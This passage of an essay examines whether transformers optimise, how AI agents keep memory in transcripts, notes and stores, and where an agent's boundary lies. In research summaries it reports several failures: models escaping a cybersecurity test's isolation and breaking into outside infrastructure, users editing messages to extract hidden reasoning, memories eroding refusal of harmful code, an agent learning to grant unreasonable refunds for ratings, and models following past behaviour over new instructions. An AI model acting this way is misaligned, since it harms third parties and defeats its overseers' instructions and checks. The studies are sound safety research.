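The online commentator nostalgebraist, quoted in *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, thought that calling these networks optimisers was "vacuous". The layers described above calculate the gradient of one particular loss, the squared error. They contain no general method for reducing a loss that could be applied to a different one. If that counts as optimising, then any program counts, because we can always invent a function that its behaviour maximises.

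The objection matters in practice when, for example, a prompt gives the answers 1, 1 and 10 for the same input. The average, 4, minimises the total squared error, while 1 minimises the total absolute error. A network with squared error built in will move towards 4 even if the person writing the prompt would prefer to ignore the outlier. It is also doubtful that a formula built into the layers is the kind of explicit objective that Hubinger and colleagues require. But requiring an optimiser to accept any new objective would be too strict, since it would exclude a chess engine that can only play to win.

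These small networks also differ from real language models. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that the experiments trained networks specifically to learn from examples, whereas language models acquire this ability from ordinary text. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* lists questions that the theory would have to answer for a model such as GPT, including how the model gets a loss function from a prompt in plain English.

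### What newer work has confirmed and corrected

Work since 2025 has strengthened the case that transformers can contain learning algorithms. Much of it concerns temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that moves the estimated value of a state towards the reward that follows plus the discounted value of the next state. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes weights that make each layer of a transformer perform one round of these updates on the experience in its prompt. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) constructs a version for softmax attention, the kind that language models normally use. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that one simplified layer can perform many rounds if it writes out its intermediate estimates and reads them back.

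These constructions show what a transformer can do, but training may produce something else. Fang (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a transformer on navigation-like planning tasks modelled on rodent experiments. The strategy it learned matched neither the standard methods that learn values directly nor those that plan with a model of the environment. The network stored intermediate calculations alongside its memories of the environment and used them when making a decision.

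In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that a prompt has exactly the same effect on a transformer block as a small change in the block's weights. For example, suppose the block multiplies the output of its attention layer by a weight of 3, and the prompt raises that output from 2 to 4. The result is 3 × 4 = 12. Without the prompt, a weight of 6 would give the same result, since 6 × 2 = 12.

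As Dherin and colleagues acknowledge, the network never calculates this new weight. They also point out that any series of additive changes can be written as gradient descent on some suitably chosen loss, so writing the changes in that form is little evidence that the network is doing gradient descent. The equivalent change also depends on the token being processed, so a prompt is not generally equivalent to a single new set of weights. The theorem holds even for an untrained network. Dherin and colleagues do find an exact match with a step of ordinary gradient descent, but only for simplified attention with specially chosen weights. For standard attention, their evidence comes from experiments on simple regression tasks, where the implied weight changes followed a course similar to that of real training.

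Other recent results count against a single explanation. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) reports that language models' behaviour on classification prompts resembles both gradient descent and nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the labels of the most similar examples. Because the behaviour fits both methods, we can't use it to determine which one a model uses.

Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, found that a transformer used two mechanisms for one task. The model saw pieces of several labelled number sequences and had to continue one of them when its label reappeared. It used the label to predict the first item, but from the second item on it largely ignored the label and inferred the sequence from the item it had just seen. Separate circuits did the two jobs, and the model learned to continue a sequence much earlier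 in training than it learned to restart one. The researchers found a similar gap when they tested saved versions of the language model OLMo on translation.

Frozen transformers can learn from their input, and some small ones do so by a recognisable optimisation procedure. The evidence does not support the claim that language models generally learn from prompts by gradient descent.

### Learning about the world and having a goal

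Learning of this kind does not by itself give a system a goal. Ten of the 14 tasks that Mikulik and colleagues studied involved only prediction. A network that predicts the next toss of a biased coin can keep the same two counters as a bandit player and update them in the same way. After three heads and one tail, it predicts heads with probability 4/6. Unlike the predictor, the bandit player acts on what it has learned to bring about an outcome, because it uses its counters to choose which arm to pull and its choices affect how much it wins.

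Adaptation makes it more reasonable to attribute a goal to a system that acts. A fixed rule of pulling the left arm wins often only if the left arm is good. The trained network finds the better arm wherever it is, so we can predict its choices across many bandits, including ones it has never played, by assuming that it tries to win. A thermostat handles a narrower range of circumstances, although it needs no memory to pursue its simpler target.

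However, the network can adapt only how it pursues its goal, not the goal itself. Suppose its owner decides halfway through a game that losses are now better than wins, but the network still receives a 1 for each win. A network trained only to collect 1s will keep looking for the arm that wins most often, and the more it learns, the worse it will do by the owner's new standard. Its activations record which arm wins most often, but its frozen weights determine how it uses that information.

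Training can also change how a network uses what it remembers. Bayes-optimal agents maximise average reward regardless of risk. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes changes to the training procedure that make agents sensitive to risk or to their uncertainty about a situation. Two networks with the same counts for both arms of a bandit could therefore choose differently, because one avoids arms it has rarely tried.

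## State held outside the network, and where the system ends

When a language model learns from examples in its prompt, the record of those examples is in the text, not in the weights. Conversation also relies on the text. OpenAI's developer guide describes each request to its models as independent and stateless, so to hold a conversation, the developer's program keeps a transcript and sends it back with every new message. Anthropic describes its interface the same way.

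If h_t is the transcript after t rounds, x_t the user's message and y_t the reply, then

y_t = f(h_(t-1), x_t)

h_t = h_(t-1) followed by x_t and y_t

The network computes f, and the surrounding program does the second step, which only adds text to a file. Suppose a user gives her name in her first message and asks for it in her fourth. The fourth request contains all four messages and the three earlier replies, so the model's input includes her name. If the program sent only the fourth message, the same model could output the right name only by chance.

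Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, points out that a user sees a system that turns a message into a reply, while the underlying function takes a message and a history and returns a reply and a longer history. The client software hides the step that feeds the history back in. The model alone is memoryless, so the system has state only if it includes the transcript.

Resending the whole transcript each round is wasteful. If each round adds 200 tokens, the fiftieth request contains 10,000 tokens, and all fifty together contain 255,000. The key-value cache avoids most of the repeated computation. The software can rebuild a lost cache from the transcript, so only losing the transcript is permanent. OpenAI can also store the transcript on its servers so that the developer can send an identifier instead, but the model still receives the earlier messages as input.

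### Recomputing a state from the record

The 2020 debate about whether the bandit-playing networks were really learning also covered whether this arrangement is as good as a recurrent state. GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, had no recurrence, yet it too improved with examples. Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, argued that there is no real difference between having the history and having a recurrent state. A recurrent state is a function of the history, and usually loses some of it. A large and deep enough network that sees the whole history can therefore recompute anything a recurrent network would have stored. A model that could see only one token at a time would be as limited as a recurrent network without its hidden state.

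"Deep enough" is a demanding condition, because a recurrent network that has read 10,000 tokens has updated its state 10,000 times in sequence, far more steps than a transformer has layers.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, objected that the equivalence holds only for agents with unlimited computing power. Her counterexample uses a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to invert. Multiplying two primes is the standard candidate. Anyone can work out that 101 × 113 = 11,413, but nobody knows a practical way to recover two random 1,000-digit primes from their product on an ordinary computer. The game has three steps:

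1. Player A secretly writes down a string of bits, x.
2. Player B announces a string y.
3. Player B announces a string z.

If y is not f(z), A scores 1. Otherwise, A scores the fraction of bits on which x and y agree. B wants A's score to be low, so B should pick z at random, compute y = f(z), announce y, and then reveal z. A recurrent player can do this by storing z between its two moves, but a player with only the transcript sees y at step 3 and would have to invert f to recover a suitable z.

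Such a player has some ways round the problem, with different costs:

| How B plays | A's average score |
|---|---|
| picks a random z and stores it | 0.50 |
| announces a random y, then fails to invert f | 1 |
| uses the same z every time, once A has learned the y it gives | 1 |
| picks from a fixed list of 1,000 z's, then tests each one against y | about 0.51 |

The last row assumes that A knows the list and that the 1,000 values of y look like random strings. A's best reply is then to guess, for each bit, the value that most of the strings have, which gains little. The list works because it is short enough to search again at step 3, so a player without memory loses little in the game as Kosoy scored it. The counterexample is stronger if A must guess y exactly to win. A would win one game in 1,000 against a player who uses the list, and practically none against a player who stores a fresh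 z. A list long enough to match that second player would be too long to search.

Branwen replied that recurrent networks are usually deterministic. A deterministic player gains nothing by storing z, because it would choose the same z again from the same history. So the counterexample depends on random choice as well as memory. Kosoy accepted that both kinds of network could be given random bits, and then conceded that the difference was "not a big deal". If random bits are mixed into the transformer's input, its history contains the bits it used to choose z, so it can work out z again.

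This repair works only if the bits stay in B's record and A does not see them. Kosoy's concession therefore replaces a private state inside the network with a private record outside it. A transcript that both players can read would not work.

### Decisions that leave no trace

Dobrev (2013), in *Comparison between the two definitions of AI*, makes a similar argument about ordinary decisions. He criticises Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter for treating an intelligent device as a strategy, a function from its whole life history to its next action. Suppose you are walking to the fridge for a beer, having decided to fetch it ten seconds ago. If someone had asked you for the beer, the request would be in your life history. If you made the decision yourself and have no memory, your history shows only that you are walking towards the fridge, and you could be going for milk.

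The argument fails if a fixed rule determined the decision from the history, because you could apply the rule again to everything that happened before you set off. If the decision was random, you could make a new one when you open the door. You would lose nothing unless you had already acted on the first decision, for instance by taking out a beer glass, and then taking it out would be part of the history.

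In the guessing game hangman, a host can delay choosing a word without the guesser being able to tell. Suppose the board shows C_T and the only possible words are CAT, COT and CUT. A host who picked a word at random beforehand says yes to the letter A one time in three. A host who picked nothing can also say yes one time in three. If the answer is no, two words remain, and the host says yes to O half the time. Each word still comes up in a third of games, so no opponent could tell the two hosts apart by playing. In 1953 the mathematician Harold Kuhn proved more generally that, in games where a player never forgets what it has seen and done, choosing a whole plan at random beforehand gives no advantage over choosing at random at each move.

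Kuhn's result ignores how much computation a strategy takes, which matters in Kosoy's game. The result also assumes that nobody can rewind the game. An opponent who returned to the same point several times and asked for the word would get the same answer each time from the first host and different answers from the second.

### Testing language models for a hidden choice

Researchers can rewind a language model by sending the same transcript again with a different final question. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this with 17 models in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. They asked each model to think of a number from 1 to 10 without saying it, then asked in separate conversations whether it was each of the ten numbers, 200 times per number. If a model had chosen a number and answered honestly, the fractions of yes answers for the ten numbers would add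 up to 1.

For seven of the models, the total was exactly zero because they answered no to every number. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 for the range 1 to 10, but its closeness to the ideal of 1 was probably a coincidence, because its total was 2.18 for the range 1 to 3 and almost zero for 1 to 40. Even a total of 1 would not prove that a model had memory, because a memoryless rule that says yes only to seven would also total 1. Seven was the number the models said yes to most often.

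Huang and colleagues' second experiment is weaker evidence about memory. The model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in 13.5 per cent of trials. When the researchers told it the object at every step, it still contradicted itself in 158 of 200 trials, and adding the correct rankings of all the objects reduced this only to 145. Most of the contradictions therefore have a cause other than a missing memory of the object.

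Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, compared an unstated choice with a stated one more directly. He showed two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten options, told them to choose one secretly, and had them answer only "DONE". Every run had the same transcript and left the model in the same state, so no run could contain a choice of its own. When he later asked what the choice had been, the answers were spread across the ten options. When he added to the context that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave that option about 99.9 per cent of the probability. Once a model's own choice was in the transcript, the model kept to it in about 99 per cent of cases.

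#### Hangman with and without private notes

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested whether a private record solves the problem. Their models hosted hangman, or played a patient with a hidden illness for a medical student to diagnose. After four turns, the researchers split the conversation into branches. In one they asked for the secret, and in the others they asked whether it was one of five candidates, testing a single candidate in each branch. All five fitted the answers so far. A model passed if it confirmed the secret it revealed, denied the other four candidates and had not already given the secret away. The table gives the range of pass rates across four models, with 50 games for each.

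| What the model could read each turn | Hangman | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| the public transcript | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| the transcript and one of four existing memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| the transcript and all its earlier private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| the transcript and private notes that it rewrote every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The existing memory systems mostly failed because they store and retrieve what the two sides have said, and the secret was never stated in the conversation. The private notes usually took under 100 tokens, about a tenth of the length of the full reasoning. But Qwen3 32B's best pass rate in hangman was 12 per cent when it could decide when to update its notes, compared with 92 per cent when the program made it rewrite them every turn. The same model did badly in the diagnosis task even with notes.

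Baldelli and colleagues also give a proof that no agent restricted to the public transcript can both leave more than one secret possible and answer consistently with one fixed secret. Suppose two words are still possible and the next guess should get a different answer for each. The agent sees the same transcript whichever word is the secret, so it must give the same answer in both cases, or choose among answers with the same probabilities.

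The proof assumes that something other than the transcript determines the correct word. A host that always uses the word "lantern" can answer every guess correctly without notes, and an opponent who has not seen its weights cannot work out the word early. A host could also derive its word from the opening message, say by counting the letters and turning to that entry in a dictionary. So the theorem applies to secrets that the agent chooses afresh and cannot recompute, like Kosoy's z. The experiments show that the models did not reliably use either trick.

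Both experiments on hangman and similar games describe an interface that is becoming outdated. Baldelli and colleagues say that chat systems discard a model's private reasoning between turns. According to OpenAI, its GPT-5.6 models by default receive their available reasoning from earlier turns, in a form that developers cannot read, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 keeps all its earlier reasoning through a conversation. A model that states its chosen word in its reasoning can now read that word on the next turn.

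### Who can change the record

Another participant in the 2020 debate thought the main practical difference was that a recurrent network writes its own state, whereas GPT-3 had no control over the history it was given. A developer could cut out half the conversation or insert replies the model never gave, and the model would continue from there.

When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can read at once, outside software commonly replaces the older part with a summary, a process called compaction. Waites triggered compaction deliberately and then asked the agent whether it had experienced it. The agent said no. It could describe the summary in its context accurately, but said it was a briefing that the system had provided at the start. The agent had no record of a time before the summary to compare it with. After Waites added one line to the input giving the number of compactions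 so far, the same model answered correctly.

Companies can also protect parts of the record. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company's interface returns a model's reasoning to the developer as encrypted blocks, which the developer's program sends back on the next turn. Some users had edited the messages that came before a block to make Claude print the reasoning inside it. On the newest models, the interface now checks whether the earlier messages match those that produced the block. If they don't, it returns an error, or drops the block if the developer has chosen that option. The secret word in a game of hangman could therefore be stored outside the network and pass through the opponent's own computer every turn without the opponent being able to read it.

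Recurrence doesn't guarantee that a model controls its own memory either. Fu and colleagues overwrote a model's recurrent state with one from another conversation, and the model had no control over the change. Whether a system's memory is safe from tampering depends more on who has access to the machine and what the software checks than on whether the memory is stored as activations or text.

### Using the surroundings as memory

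An agent with a memoryless policy can also write its own record, as the corridor robot could with a chalk mark. In *Learning Policies with External Memory* (1999), Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling gave a learning agent extra actions that set or cleared bits outside it. Its next observation included those bits, so it only had to learn a memoryless policy.

Take a cart that carries parcels along a track from a loading bay on the left to an unloading bay on the right. It loads and unloads automatically but cannot sense whether it is carrying anything, and the track between the bays looks the same everywhere. A fixed rule based on that view would always send it the same way in the middle, so it would never complete a second delivery. A lamp that the cart can see and switch from anywhere solves the problem:

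| Where the cart is | Lamp off | Lamp on |
|---|---|---|
| loading bay | switch the lamp on | move right |
| middle | move left | move right |
| unloading bay | move left | switch the lamp off |

This table never changes and does not use any history, yet the cart delivers parcels indefinitely. If a passer-by switches the lamp off while the cart is taking a parcel to the right, the cart returns to the loading bay, then sets out again.

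External bits make learning harder in one respect. The cart has to learn two things together, when to switch the lamp on and how to respond to it, because neither is useful without the other.

Ant colonies also hold memory outside the animal, in scent trails. In 1989 Simon Goss and colleagues gave colonies of Argentine ants a bridge to food with two branches, one twice as long as the other. The ants lay scent as they walk and tend to follow the stronger trail. Those that happened to take the short branch got back sooner, so it gained scent faster, and most of the traffic ended up there. The scent also evaporates, so a trail to food that has run out gradually fades. Individual ants of many species remember landmarks and routes, but no ant here had to compare the two lengths, because the scent on the branches recorded which was shorter.

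The cart and the ants leave marks, either as a separate step or as a by-product of moving. In other tasks, the work itself shows how much has been done. Someone with a weekly pill box can tell from the empty Tuesday compartment that they have taken that day's pill, and a painter can see where to continue on a half-painted fence. These tasks need no additional memory as long as the worker can see what is already done.

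### Drawing the boundary

Whether the lamp counts as memory depends on whether we treat it as part of the cart. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that agency as a whole depends on choices like this. They start from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer has to make an independent choice before judging any of these four conditions.

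They illustrate the boundary problem with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person feeling their way with a stick. The stick could be part of the person or part of the world being explored. Whether a policy is adaptive depends on what counts as a change. A policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if we regard it as one fixed function from inputs to outputs. By the second standard, a frozen network can never adapt, however much its answers vary with the conversation.

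Where we draw the system's boundary makes a difference when a language model keeps notes in an external file. Suppose a program calls a frozen model once an hour, gives it the notes and the latest train prices, carries out the actions the model outputs, and saves the revised notes. The first note is an instruction to buy the cheapest ticket to Leeds before Friday.

| What we count as the system | Its internal state | Its goal | If someone changes "cheapest" to "fastest" |
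|---|---|---|---|
| the network | none | given to it each hour | it receives a different instruction |
| the network and the notes | the notes | part of the system | someone has altered its goal |
| the network, the notes and the program | the notes and the schedule | part of the system | someone has altered its goal |

Under the 2018 definition, which requires an input and an internal state, the two larger systems are agents but the network is not. Only the largest can start its own next step. Yet all three rows describe the same events, including the same ticket purchase. As with the corridor robot's switch, we can apply the definition only after deciding where the system ends.

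The choice of frame seems less arbitrary than Abel and colleagues claim. They acknowledge that they have not worked out which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and suggest that predictive power might be one. For a given purpose, some boundaries are clearly better than others. An inspector who wants to know whether the ticket buyer can pursue a plan for a week has to include the notes and the program, because testing the network on single inputs would miss the plan. An engineer who wants to know what retraining could change should look at the network. Once they have fixed the boundary, whether anything inside it carries information forward is a factual question they can test by swapping the notes.

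#### Whose goal is it?

Shkolnikov suggests removing parts of a system to test where a goal belongs. If a model stops pursuing a task once engineers take away the software around it, the persistence came from the software. He applies this test to an incident in which models taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped their isolation and broke into outside infrastructure. The prompt supplied the objective, while the surrounding software stored the messages, returned the results and kept calling the models until they met a stopping condition. Shkolnikov concludes that the incident is strong evidence of capability and risk, but not of agency in the models themselves.

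The test shows which part supplies the persistence. It is less useful for deciding whether the whole system has a goal, since a chess engine also got its objective from its programmers and stops when someone closes the program. For anyone whose computers the models broke into, the relevant system included the software.

#### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a person's mind can extend beyond the head. In their example, Inga wants to see an exhibition, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything important in a notebook he always carries, so he looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They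 hold that if we would count a process as part of the mind when it happened in the head, we should also count it when it happens outside.

They do not extend this to every book a person might consult. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can easily find the information in it, and trusts it automatically. He also wrote the information down because he had once accepted it, though they are less sure that this last condition is necessary. The ticket buyer's notes meet the first two conditions as long as the program supplies them every hour. Whether the model trusts the notes automatically depends on its training, since developers teach models to be suspicious of some of the text they receive. The notes fail the last condition when outside software has rewritten them, as it did in Waites's test.

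Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a mind with being part of one. A pencil helps a mathematician calculate, but the pencil doesn't think. This is a serious objection to the claim that Otto's belief is in his notebook. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the model and its notes together have state, because state requires only that stored information can affect later outputs. The ticket buyer can meet that requirement whether or not it has a mind.

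Otto and the ticket buyer also differ in where their goals are stored. If Otto lost his notebook, he would still want to see the exhibition, and a stranger who found the notebook would not start wanting to. If someone deleted the ticket buyer's notes, nothing would direct the network to buy a ticket to Leeds, but a different model given those notes could continue looking for the cheapest ticket.

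## Memory that lasts between tasks

Otto forgets addresses but remembers what he wants to do. People with more severe amnesia can adopt a goal and act on it, but may soon forget having had it. Their cases show what an agent can do when it has memory during a task but retains very little from one task to the next.

### What amnesia takes away

Henry Molaison, known as H.M., had epilepsy that no drug controlled. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed part of the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, from both sides of Molaison's brain. The seizures eased, but Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. According to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, he could hold information in mind for about 30 seconds. *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia* notes that he could still repeat a short string of digits if nobody distracted him.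 *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* reports that he did not recognise the hospital staff but later learned the layout of his house by walking through it every day.

The psychologist Brenda Milner asked Molaison to trace a star while watching his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of doing it before. Many people cite this as proof that skill is separate from knowledge. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* objects that Molaison received spoken instructions each time and used them. He could therefore understand, adopt and pursue a goal for as long as the drawing lasted, but somebody else had to give him the goal again the next day.

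A violist known as LSJ, who lost her hippocampus to encephalitis, could learn to play new music. In *New Learning of Music after Bilateral Medial Temporal Lobe Damage*, she practised pieces written for the study and still played them better 14 days later, without knowing that she had seen them before.

Kent Cochrane, known as KC, had a motorcycle accident in 1981 and afterwards could not remember any event from his life. When the neuroscientist Endel Tulving asked him what he would do tomorrow, KC described his mind as "blank". In WashU's *Those with episodic amnesia are not ‘stuck in time’* (2014), the philosopher Carl Craver rejects many scientists' conclusion that KC was trapped in the present. KC understood what time is and knew that it passes. When researchers offered him a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, he weighed the delay much as other people do. A talk summary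 from the Rotman Institute of Philosophy suggests that memory for events may play very little role in our understanding of time.

The money experiment shows that KC cared about his future. It is weaker evidence that he could pursue a project, because the researchers put both options in front of him and he didn't need to remember anything afterwards. In *Consent without memory*, Craver and Rosenbaum (2018) ask whether someone like KC can consent to take part in an experiment. Amnesia seems to leave the capacity to decide largely intact but remove much of the capacity to follow up on a decision. A person with amnesia may understand the risks and make a reasoned choice during the conversation, but an hour later they may not remember what they agreed to and so be unable to check that the researchers are keeping to it.

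### Bratman on plans

The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), argues that an intention is a commitment and not just a strong desire. Suppose a father decides on Monday to hold his daughter's party on Saturday. He keeps this intention through the week unless something gives him a reason to reconsider. The intention also raises further problems, such as where to buy a cake, and rules out conflicting options, so he turns down a Saturday shift without weighing the party against the pay again.

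Bratman argues that people make commitments because they have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. On this view, memory between tasks is close to essential, because a commitment forgotten overnight could not organise what they do the next day.

However, Bratman offers this as an account of planning agents, and allows that simpler creatures can act for a purpose without making plans. A cat stalking a bird has a goal even if it has no plans for later, and Molaison had a goal when he traced the star. Bratman's account describes a demanding kind of agency, so a system that lacks plans of this sort may still have goals.

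Even some planning is possible without memory. Like the person walking to the fridge in the previous section, the father could work out a forgotten decision again from the same reasons. This fails when the reasons don't favour one option. Suppose two friends without phones agree to meet at one of two equally good cafés. If both forget which one and each picks at random, they meet half the time. Nothing about the cafés shows which one they agreed on, so they can recover the choice only from a record. Long-term memory adds most to agency when later actions must fit an earlier choice that could easily have been different.

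### How a persistent store works

Most language-model agents get their long-term memory from a store outside the network. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, survey the designs and describe a common cycle. Take an assistant that prepares invoices:

1. Formation: after a job, the model or the surrounding program picks out what may be useful later and writes a note, such as "Hartley wants invoices in euros". It leaves most of the conversation out.
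2. Evolution: the program fits the note into the store. It may merge duplicates, or delete an older note that says "dollars".
3. Retrieval: weeks later, someone asks for a new Hartley invoice. The program commonly converts the request and every note into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and selects the few closest notes.
4. Use: the program puts those notes into the prompt with the request, and the model writes an invoice in euros.

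In symbols, with M for the store, φ for what the latest step produced, o for the current observation and Q for the task:

M_(t+1) = E(F(M_t, φ_t)) (form a note, then update the store)

m_t = R(M_t, o_t, Q) (retrieve)

a_t = π(o_t, m_t, Q) (act)

This is the two-function system of the first section, with the next-state function split in two and a retrieval step added. The policy π never changes. Hu and colleagues also point out that short-term and long-term memory need not be separate parts. The same store can serve as either, depending on when the program writes to it and reads from it.

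Some agents retrieve notes from memory once, at the start of a task, and others at every step. Hu and colleagues divide the contents of memory into facts about users and surroundings, lessons from earlier attempts, and working notes for the current job. OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, keeps its memory in ordinary text files that it reads and edits, instead of using a retrieval system.

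A different approach changes the network itself. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers memory inside the model, not external stores. Its examples include Titans and other designs that adjust some of their weights while in use. It lists drift and instability among the main risks of such updates.

| | Notes in a store | Updated weights |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | the text that the model may receive | the function from inputs to outputs |
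| When the change matters | when the program retrieves the note | possibly on any input |
| How to undo it | delete the note and anything derived from it | restore the old weights or train again |
| How to inspect it | read it | run experiments on the network |

Users of ChatGPT have tried to infer whether it remembers by retrieving from a store or by training on their conversations. In the comments on *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025), Gwern Branwen observed that the system either had information from another session or did not, with nothing in between. Retrieval would produce that pattern, whereas training should leave vaguer traces of all the user's conversations. Another commenter noted that separate weights for each user would tie that user to particular machines, which would waste capacity. Both points favour a store, though the evidence is indirect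 and dates from 2025.

### Having a record and acting on it

A retrieved note is useful only if the model acts on it. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitMemBench*, tested whether language models change their behaviour after an experience when nobody reminds them of it. The benchmark has 300 items, divided equally among three kinds of task:

- Procedural memory: the model learns an odd rule from a few examples, such as a Ω b = 2a + b², which makes 3 Ω 4 equal to 22. After 10 to 15 turns of misleading conversation, it has to apply the rule to a new case.
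- Classical conditioning: a tool fails whenever the user asks to "run diagnostics". After two unrelated turns the user asks again, and the model should avoid the tool or give a warning.
- Priming: the model meets either a vivid passage, perhaps about a volcanic eruption, or a dry technical one. It then invents something like a product name, and a second model scores how strongly the vivid theme shows through.

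Only the first attempt counts on the first two. Qin and colleagues tested 17 models, the newest from 2025, and five computer science doctoral students.

| | Procedural | Conditioning | Priming | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (best overall) | 76.3 | 69.7 | 49.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 | 75.3 | 64.0 | 49.7 | 63.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.7 | 41.7 | 48.6 | 55.7 |
| Five people | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

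The overall gap between models and people is hard to interpret. The priming score measures the strength of an influence, not correctness, and its highest band ends at 95, so the 100 per cent reported for people cannot be on the same scale. Without the priming score, DeepSeek-R1 averages 73, still well below the students. The models were much worse at learning to hold something back than at learning to prefer something, scoring 17.6 per cent against 75.0 per cent. They learned to avoid jargon with a confused user only 4 per cent of the time.

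Each test fits into about 500 tokens, so the relevant experience was still in the model's input when it answered, and the failures were not due to storage. Adding a memory system had mixed effects. One called MEM1 raised its underlying model's conditioning score from 35.7 to 63.0 but cut its procedural score from 50.7 to 27.0. Molaison got better at tracing the star without remembering that he had practised, whereas these models often had the full record in their input and did not change their behaviour.

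### Keeping an assigned goal over a long run

One might expect an agent to lose its goal over a long run by forgetting it. The experiments point to a different cause.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The opening instructions gave each model a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it held. News articles and emails from stakeholders then pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, without ordering it to switch. The main drift score measures how far the share of the budget invested in the right stocks falls under this pressure. A model that invests 80 per cent of its budget correctly without pressure and 60 per cent with it scores 0.2.

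When the prompt plainly stated a profit goal, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling them that this was their "one and only goal" reduced drift sharply. In a harder version, the instructions were to pursue profit first, as a means, and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the profit phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old ones.

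Arike and colleagues then tested possible causes. When they replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was not the main problem. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the model's replies with random text, drift increased as the examples accumulated. They suggest the models were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

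*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the test on newer models. Every model except GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, kept to the profit goal for 30 steps with almost no drift. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several carried on drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its original instructions to demand lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, the goal implied by the record of their past actions, rather than the goal in their current instructions. The version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched to lowering emissions.

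Each of these runs took place in a single context, and the assigned goal stayed in the input throughout, so a lack of memory did not cause the drift. A model that received only its instructions and the latest stock prices would have had no earlier behaviour to copy, but it would also have struggled to carry out a two-phase plan.

### The same model with and without a store

Comparing one model with and without its notes shows more directly what long-term memory does. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent work through software problems for three rounds and write down strategies that had helped. Before this, the agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4 per cent, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The weights were the same in both tests. When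 the prompt also said that the memories were for reference only, the agent refused 66.9 per cent. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the strategies' content from the effect of a longer prompt.

Their customer-service experiment shows more clearly how a memory can change behaviour. The simulated agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and stored the experience. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had come to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. In 40 cases with histories that the researchers wrote, seven leading models took harmful shortcuts of this kind 71.8 per cent of the time on average, and never without the memories. This shows that memories can easily mislead a model, but because the researchers chose the histories, the figure doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

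Shao and colleagues also studied models that trained themselves on tasks they had generated. These models became less safe too, even when the training data contained nothing harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before self-training. By contrast, an engineer could restore the original coding agent by deleting the strategies.

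Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, asked whether ordinary use can cause harm when nobody plants anything in the memory store. When they ran an email agent on messages from Enron, the energy company, violations accumulated with or without memory because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. Counting violations over time would therefore have been misleading. Instead, they saved a copy of the store after every 200 interactions and tested the model on the same 40 requests with each copy, and also with no memory. They counted a violation only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content came from the store.

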